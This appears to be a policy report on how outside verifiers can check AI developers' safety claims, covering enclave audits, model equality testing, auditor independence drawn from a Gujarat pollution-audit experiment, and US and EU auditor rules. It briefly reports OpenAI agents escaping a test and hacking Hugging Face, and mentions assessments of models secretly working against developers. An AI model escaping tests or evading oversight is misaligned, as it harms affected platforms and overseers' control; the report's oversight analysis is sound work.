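A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The chip can also sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, so outsiders can check which software that is. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions.

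1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software, creates a new encryption key and signs a fingerprint of what it is running. Both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
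5. It publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to that result.
6. When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the record and signs each answer as coming from the audited model.

The prototype worked, but slowly. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on ordinary processors because the enclaves couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs).

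| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but according to its own figures, this applies to ordinary processors without the enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU. For 300 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, the enclave would take about 45 hours and the GPU about 25 minutes, a tolerable delay for a model of this size. Schnabl and his co-authors expect an enclave that uses a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. But such enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs, and the largest models don't fit on one.

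Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the enclave, in this case Amazon Web Services. Running the audit on several companies' enclaves would make a false result easier to detect, but a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model or the test.

Attested audits could regularly re-run a fixed set of jailbreaks without revealing the prompts to the developer or the weights to the verifier. They are less useful for a disputed new claim, because the verifier gets only an overall result and can't read the doubtful answers. The fingerprint must also cover any classifiers around the model, or the audit will provide little evidence about the system that customers use. A jailbreak might also behave differently on a compressed model than on the full one.

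### Is the public model the one that was tested?

Most developers don't serve their models from enclaves, so a verifier needs another way to check that the public version matches the tested one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of answers. The verifier sends the same prompts to both versions several times, with the same settings, and measures how similar the answers are. Their best measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If *S* is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, the test calculates

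*D* = *S*(tested, tested) + *S*(public, public) − 2 × *S*(tested, public)

Suppose two answers from the tested model match in 12 positions on average, and so do two from the public model. If an answer from one model and an answer from the other also match in 12 positions on average, *D* is 0 and there is no sign of a difference. If they match in only 9, *D* is 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the verifier shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates *D* each time. If the original *D* exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the verifier concludes that the models differ.

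With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its answers. It was much less likely to detect a small reduction in numerical precision. It nearly always detected that a different model had been substituted, except when one Llama model replaced another, which it detected about three times in four. Gao and her co-authors then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar.

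*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's own. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

That warning is especially important for jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues mostly asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia, and a developer could weaken its malware classifier without changing those answers. A verifier would have to include prompts near the boundary between permitted and prohibited requests, and jailbreaks the developer claims to have fixed. The prompts should come from ordinary accounts, because a dishonest developer could recognise the verifier's account and route its prompts to the tested version.

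The test also needs the original model's answers for comparison. Anyone can generate these for Llama by downloading the original weights, but for a closed model the verifier must keep answers from the original examination. A test at the 95% level, run daily on an unchanged model, would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so a verifier should repeat the test after a positive result before accusing the developer of switching models. Most real differences will probably come from honest updates or mistakes, like the configuration problem in UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5.

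### Measuring what access adds

A randomised trial would show how much each form of access helps verifiers find vulnerabilities. An organiser would prepare frozen copies of a model with known vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks of different difficulty, a hidden backdoor, and a classifier that misses one class of requests. Some copies would have no planted flaw, to measure false alarms. The organiser would randomly assign teams with similar skills to different levels of access, then record which flaws they found and how many hours they took. Since time affects how much evaluators can do with deeper access, half the teams at each level might have one week and the other half four.

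The trial would have to be fairly large. If teams found half of the flaws with outside queries and three quarters with deeper access, the organiser would need about 58 independent searches at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An experiment on verifier access should test confirming a flaw separately from finding one. Some teams would receive a written report to check, while others would look for flaws without one. If deeper access helped the second group much more than the first, developers could give most verifiers a stored copy of the system and the relevant logs, and reserve access to the weights for the few audits that look for unknown flaws.

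## Can a verifier be independent of the developer it checks?

A verifier who needs a stored copy of a model or the developer's logs has to get them from the developer. The developer can therefore influence who does the checking, how thoroughly and for how long, and may also pay for the work. Even an honest verifier may then have reasons to avoid a finding that the developer would dislike. Checking a vulnerability involves many small judgments, such as whether to score a borderline answer as a failed attempt, stop after 50 attempts, or mark a jailbreak 0 instead of 1 for capability gain.

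### How dependence can change a finding

A verifier that earns most of its income from a few developers may lose a client if it reports a serious jailbreak. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it as a consultant. Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

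The verifier's staff may also have a personal interest in the outcome. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell. A finding that delayed a launch could cost these people money. Others may hope to work for the developer later and not want to offend it.

Free access can make a verifier dependent on a developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it works with unreleased models and gets some of its computing power free. It has disclosed that both give it a reason to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw these benefits.

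Developers can also limit what a verifier finds by controlling its access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Short tests usually favour the developer because they miss subtler weaknesses.

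A developer that chooses its verifiers can rehire the lenient ones. If it also controls publication, it can mislead the public even when every verifier is honest. Suppose a fix still lets 1% of attempts through. A verifier who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed. If the developer hires five such verifiers, there is a 90% chance that at least one will see none succeed, and the developer can publish that report alone.

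A verifier that depends on someone other than the developer it checks can be biased against that developer. A non-profit whose donors worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result, and a verifier that works mainly for one developer may be too hard on that developer's competitors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce these pressures comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

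Under the existing safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factories still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

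Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different system. Their study covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules, which had four parts, and left the other 240 under the old ones.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
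- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

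| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Average amount by which auditors understated pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

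Some firms were auditing factories in both groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

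Because the experiment tested the four changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when payment for accuracy began. This suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise when they started. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

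### What carries over to AI

Under Gujarat's old rules, certification, a limit on years with one client and the threat of losing the right to work did not keep auditors honest while the factories chose and paid them. Similar rules for AI verifiers might fail for the same reason.

Repeat checks should work well for reported jailbreaks. If the developer keeps a frozen copy of the system, a second team can run the same technique on it, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings. A 20% chance of a repeat check is a strong deterrent for verifiers who handle many cases, because one who wrongly dismisses ten jailbreaks has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. A verifier who does two large audits a year and gets both wrong has only a 36% chance, so large audits would need more frequent checks.

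Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can test a frontier model. The experiment drew its auditors from 42 firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and far fewer evaluators are available for frontier AI. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If only two teams can judge a biological jailbreak and one has recently worked for the developer, the organiser has no real choice. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields.

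The Gujarat regulator could punish factories for bad results. In the year before the study, about 10% of the factories had their electricity or other utilities disconnected at least once. An AI verifier usually works at the developer's invitation, and the developer decides what to do with the results. More accurate reports on jailbreaks might therefore have less effect than the pollution audits did, unless governments or customers act on the reports.

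### Who paid the verifiers in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. The investigators' report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, so METR's reliance on OpenAI for access did not prevent an embarrassing report. But OpenAI chose the investigators and supplied the records, and the investigators called their work brief.

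METR can afford to turn down fees because it has donors. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. A group without such donors might have to charge the developer or decline the work.

Anthropic pays its embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors given continuing access to work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to bring them in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said on 12 September that his company would do the same. In mid-September Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They will have access similar to an employee's, and will test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models act in line with human values.

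Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, neither company mentioned this potential conflict of interest in its press release. Nothing suggests that Faculty has softened a finding, but Andersen similarly audited Enron while doing other business with it. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". It was also discussing trials of some parts of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds.

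On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. CNBC reported that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and who they would report to. A company could probably keep its promise by hiring an evaluator of its choice to answer a few narrow questions.

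### The dismissals at OpenAI

Verifiers also depend on the developer's staff, who know where the relevant records are and what is missing from the documents. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, during which Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The third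 researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It later told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), also quotes an internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

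The public statements don't show who is right. A developer may have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets without permission. But if the person's colleagues don't know what they are allowed to share, they may tell verifiers less than they could. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. If employees are that afraid, a verifier might get accurate answers to its questions but never hear about a problem it didn't know to ask about.

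Clear written rules on what staff may tell a verifier would protect both the staff and the company. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

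On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, most of which concern alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends.

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
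| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, to find faults and improve alignment |
| METR | Separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss |

Depending on the assignment, assessors can examine saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Few outside evaluators have had this much access, but it is less than the "employee level" access Altman promised. An NPR report carried in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assignments were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

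If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So such an employee can't discuss worries about a safeguard with Apollo in confidence, and after the October dismissals some may prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

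Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations good choices but says the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks for much less.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Helping to debug a model would make Goodfire a poor choice to verify that model later, because Goodfire would partly be judging its own work.

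Embedded evaluators may also come to see things as the developer does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives reduced bias in Gujarat, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. An embedded evaluator may work alongside the same engineers for months.

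None of the four assignments, as described, includes checking jailbreaks that outsiders report. An assessor who already had access to saved models and monitoring systems could check them faster than a newcomer, and OpenAI could add this task to a later phase.

### What each safeguard would fix

Several remedies could make verifiers more independent, but none deals with every form of dependence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, with cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also call for urgent work on new ways to pay auditors.

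Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the verifiers, so a developer could no longer drop a strict verifier or reward a lenient one. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at AAL-1, according to cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues. Developers could still threaten to leave the fund if they disliked the findings, unless the law required them to contribute. Public funding would avoid this problem, but the government has its own interests in the findings, as it did in the Fable 5 dispute.

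Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their verifiers. It suits simple tasks that many teams can do, such as checking whether a known jailbreak still works. For specialised work, the fund could choose a verifier and publish its reasons. A developer might still try to hinder a verifier it doesn't want by giving it poor access, so every verifier would need the same guaranteed minimum level of access.

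A flat fee prevents a developer from paying more for a favourable result, though the verifier may still hope for another contract. A fund could pay extra when a second team gets the same result, as in the second year of the Gujarat experiment. The second team must not know the first team's answer, or both could earn more by agreeing. Bug bounties usually pay finders only if their jailbreak works. This makes sense for discovery, but the people who check the report should earn the same whether or not it is true.

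Cooling-off periods would stop someone from assessing a developer one month and joining it the next. They would not deal with shares, which evaluators would have to sell or give up to work on that developer's models. Long periods would also exclude many of the few people with the right skills. For a short check of one jailbreak, keeping people away from cases that involve a recent employer may be enough.

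Disclosure helps readers judge a report but leaves the conflict of interest in place. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations and includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1 that it had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. Readers could see how limited the test was, but SecureBio got no extra time. The forum also has a tie worth disclosing, because its chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

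Standard terms would strengthen evaluators' bargaining position if enough evaluators refused to accept less. If every qualified evaluator insisted on 20 business days, a developer couldn't find one that would accept five. An evaluator that refused alone would probably lose the work. Kokotajlo therefore wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

If a developer had to announce each assessment before it began, and publication were guaranteed, it could not hide four bad reports and publish only the fifth. The contract could set a publication deadline and allow deletions only for stated reasons, such as to withhold a jailbreak that still works. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors and giving company boards, and sometimes regulators, the full report when the public version has deletions. The verifier should also be free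 to say whether the deletions affect its conclusions. Even with these rules, a verifier may soften its wording before anyone else sees the report. Developers have strong reasons to care about that wording, especially when they face lawsuits like the one California filed against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. The experience in Gujarat suggests that the threat of revocation would not be enough, and that the body should also repeat a random sample of auditors' tests. For reported jailbreaks, these repeat tests and payment from a common fund look like the best reforms to try first, because they need fewer specialists than full random assignment and could begin with jailbreaks that developers have already fixed.

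### A trial with AI verifiers

Nobody has measured how much payment by developers distorts findings about jailbreaks, but a trial like the one in Gujarat could do so. Several developers would supply stored copies of their systems and a collection of past jailbreak reports. The organiser would randomly assign some cases to verifiers chosen and paid by the developers, and the rest to verifiers chosen by the organiser and paid from a common fund. All verifiers would receive the same fees, time and access. A separate team, unaware of the verifiers' conclusions, would then repeat the tests.

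The main result would be how often each group dismissed a genuine jailbreak or declared a failed fix successful. The organiser should also include some false reports to learn whether verifiers without ties to the developer are too quick to confirm a jailbreak.

If the two groups made such mistakes as often as auditors did in Gujarat, 29% and 5% of the time, about 38 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 20% and 10%, each group would need about 200 cases, and more if a few verifiers handled most of them. Adding one group in which only the payer changed and another in which only the party choosing the verifier changed would separate the effects of these two changes, which the Gujarat experiment could not do.

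In Gujarat, auditors under the old rules did not know that anyone might repeat their readings. The verifiers paid by developers should not expect repeat checks either. If they did, they might work more carefully than usual, which would make the effect of payment look smaller than it is.

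## Who qualifies as a verifier under current laws and standards

Anyone assigning verifiers to developers first needs a list of qualified bodies. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that begin to define such bodies, and the European Union already had rules on external evaluators. Most of these rules cover auditors who check whether a developer complies with the law, so they apply only indirectly to someone who confirms a jailbreak.

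### California's voluntary designation

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets an auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be recognised as an independent verification organization (IVO) with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Developers do not have to hire an IVO.

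When setting the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, whether its staff have "sufficient technical expertise", and how it manages conflicts of interest. The company being assessed must also not control the applicant. An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer can therefore still choose and pay its verifier, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

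The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. These must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, departures from proper standards, doubts about competence or integrity, and "lapses in cybersecurity". The minimum criteria for designation don't mention security. Unless the agency adds a security requirement, a body could become an IVO without showing that it can protect a working jailbreak, and lose the designation only after leaking one.

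An earlier draft of the bill came closer to describing the work of a jailbreak verifier, because it would have asked whether an IVO could assess a system's "safety, efficacy, reliability, security, and robustness" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). An organisation with little experience of attacking models could meet the enacted wording if its method was well designed on paper. However, applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the agency could ask for a protocol for testing jailbreaks.

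If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The developer could cite a clean audit, and the plaintiff could reply that the auditors never tried the technique that caused the harm.

### California's register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

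A researcher who sends a jailbreak to a bug bounty would not need to register. It is less clear whether a firm that a developer hires to test a classifier would need to. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework to using a classifier against malware, a test of that classifier might be a covered audit. The agency could settle this by regulation.

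To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications or accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that lists the standards it applies. It doesn't have to pass an examination or hold any accreditation. The law requires a registered auditor to staff each audit with people who collectively have the necessary skills, including any specialised expertise. They must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and their report must describe any important gaps in their access. An auditor can't assess a system that it materially helped to design or run, which would rule out a group that had helped debug the same model.

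Earlier drafts had two 12-month bans on moving between auditor and developer. The first stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law only forbids people to seek, negotiate or accept such a job during the audit, so a tester could open job talks with the developer as soon as the audit ends. The second ban stopped auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous year. The final law keeps this ban only for individuals who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or materially participated in it.

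Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants are used to collecting evidence and resisting pressure from clients, and they can lose their licences. Their professional code also requires competence, so a firm with no AI specialists should hire some or decline the work. But the agency could not easily enforce that requirement itself, and the accountancy board has no obvious way to judge whether a team knew how to test a jailbreak.

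The law sets no security standard for auditors, although it requires them to keep the evidence for their findings for at least ten years. If an audit included jailbreaks, that evidence might contain working prompts and harmful answers. An earlier draft limited when auditors could disclose confidential information, but the enacted law does not, so developers would have to restrict disclosure by contract.

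### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must hire a third party every year for an independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet the thresholds, whichever is later.

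In Illinois, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, that experience can be in the past, and those experts don't have to work on the audit, though the published report must list everyone who did. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

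Illinois leaves security to the developer, which may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. California requires auditors to keep whatever is needed to support their results. These rules could conflict for a firm that audits one developer under both laws, so the firm would need a contract that lets it keep enough evidence to satisfy California.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. An auditor might find, without repeating any tests, that a developer had tested its safeguards as promised. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls. These could include how the developer handles jailbreak reports, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to confirm any of those reports.

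An auditor who did examine a jailbreak would use a different baseline from the one in the industry's severity scales. The Act covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not use this exclusion just by showing that weaker AI models give the same answer, as Anthropic mainly argued about Fable 5. The auditor would have to check whether the information is available in textbooks, websites or ordinary software.

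### External evaluators in the EU

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An evaluator qualifies by meeting three conditions:

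- It has significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has suitable security protocols, both internal and external.
- It has agreed to protect confidential commercial information, if it needs access to any.

The Code's rules for evaluators come closer than any other rules in force to describing a verifier of jailbreaks. An evaluator needs experience testing models and knowledge of the particular risk, so one who qualifies for cyberattacks might not qualify for biological weapons. But the Code doesn't specify how much experience is enough, and the developer picks the evaluator.

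A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It can also skip it if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception makes sense given the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a developer a reason to apply the qualifications strictly to an evaluator it doesn't want.

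For models already on the market, signatories to the Code separately commit to giving enough external evaluators free access, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and to publishing their criteria for selecting evaluators. These evaluators would be better placed than most to check a jailbreak reported after launch.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do this. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The developer does not choose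 the verifier or decide whether to give it access. But the conditions for experts are general enough that a good machine-learning researcher with no experience of jailbreaks could meet them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. MLex (2026) reported in September that it had not advanced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

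The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, with nearly the same rules for auditors as in Illinois. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would continually assess whether their safeguards and practices were adequate, and report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

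A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs, with advice from panels of experts on particular risks. Applicants would submit their methods and the technical qualifications of their staff and subcontractors. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist but would remain responsible for it. For example, a general audit firm could hire a small team to test jailbreaks.

Applicants must show independence from the AI industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes this as independence from the client, but the wording is much broader. A strict reading could exclude a group that tests models for several developers, or one like METR that accepts free computing power from them. The requirement might instead mean only that no AI company owns or controls the verifier. The regulations would have to specify which meaning applies.

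The bill's most original rule would revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified were not acceptably safe, unless the IVO could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Judging verifiers by results is better than judging them by paperwork, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might keep its licence for years before a failure exposed it. Repeating a sample of the IVO's tests would expose careless work much sooner. The bill also defines a model as acceptably safe if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and an IVO could argue almost indefinitely about whether a model met that definition.

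The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning audits of frontier AI, which could include the Illinois requirement. Meanwhile, Virginia and Connecticut have separately set up working groups and pilot programmes on independent verification, MLex reports.

The table compares what each set of rules asks of a verifier.

| | Competence | Independence | Security | Status |
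|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Able to assess risks and choose methods; expert staff | Free of the developer's control; pay can't depend on results | Lapses can lead to suspension | Voluntary; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Team collectively has the skills; accountants follow their own rules | No conflicting interests; no audit of own work | No standard set | Compulsory for covered audits from January 2029 |
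| Illinois, SB 315 | Experience of employing or hiring frontier safety experts | No financial interest either way; pay can't depend on results | Developer may set the rules | Annual audits from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Expertise in the risk; experience of evaluating models | Independent of the developer | Suitable protocols; confidentiality | In use by signatories |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Expertise in AI | Independent of all AI providers | Confidentiality duties | At the Commission's decision |
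| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs | Qualified staff and an approved plan | Independent of the AI industry | Developer may set narrow rules | Not enacted |

### What accreditation would add

A register shows who is in business, and a government designation shows that an agency accepted someone's application. Accreditation is more demanding because a specialised body, such as UKAS in Britain or A2LA in the United States, checks an organisation against a published standard, watches its staff at work and returns regularly. The body also limits the accreditation to a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water can't claim accreditation for measuring bacteria.

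None of the rules in the table requires accreditation. California's register only lists any accreditation an auditor already has, and SB 813 calls for the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. Three international standards could be useful.

*ISO/IEC 17025* requires testing laboratories to be impartial, use competent staff and validated methods, estimate the uncertainty of their results and keep enough records for someone to repeat the work. They must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. A verifier that runs a jailbreak 300 times and reports a success rate needs much the same practices. Laboratories that test encryption products for the US government are already accredited to this standard, but they test against detailed requirements that stay the same for years.

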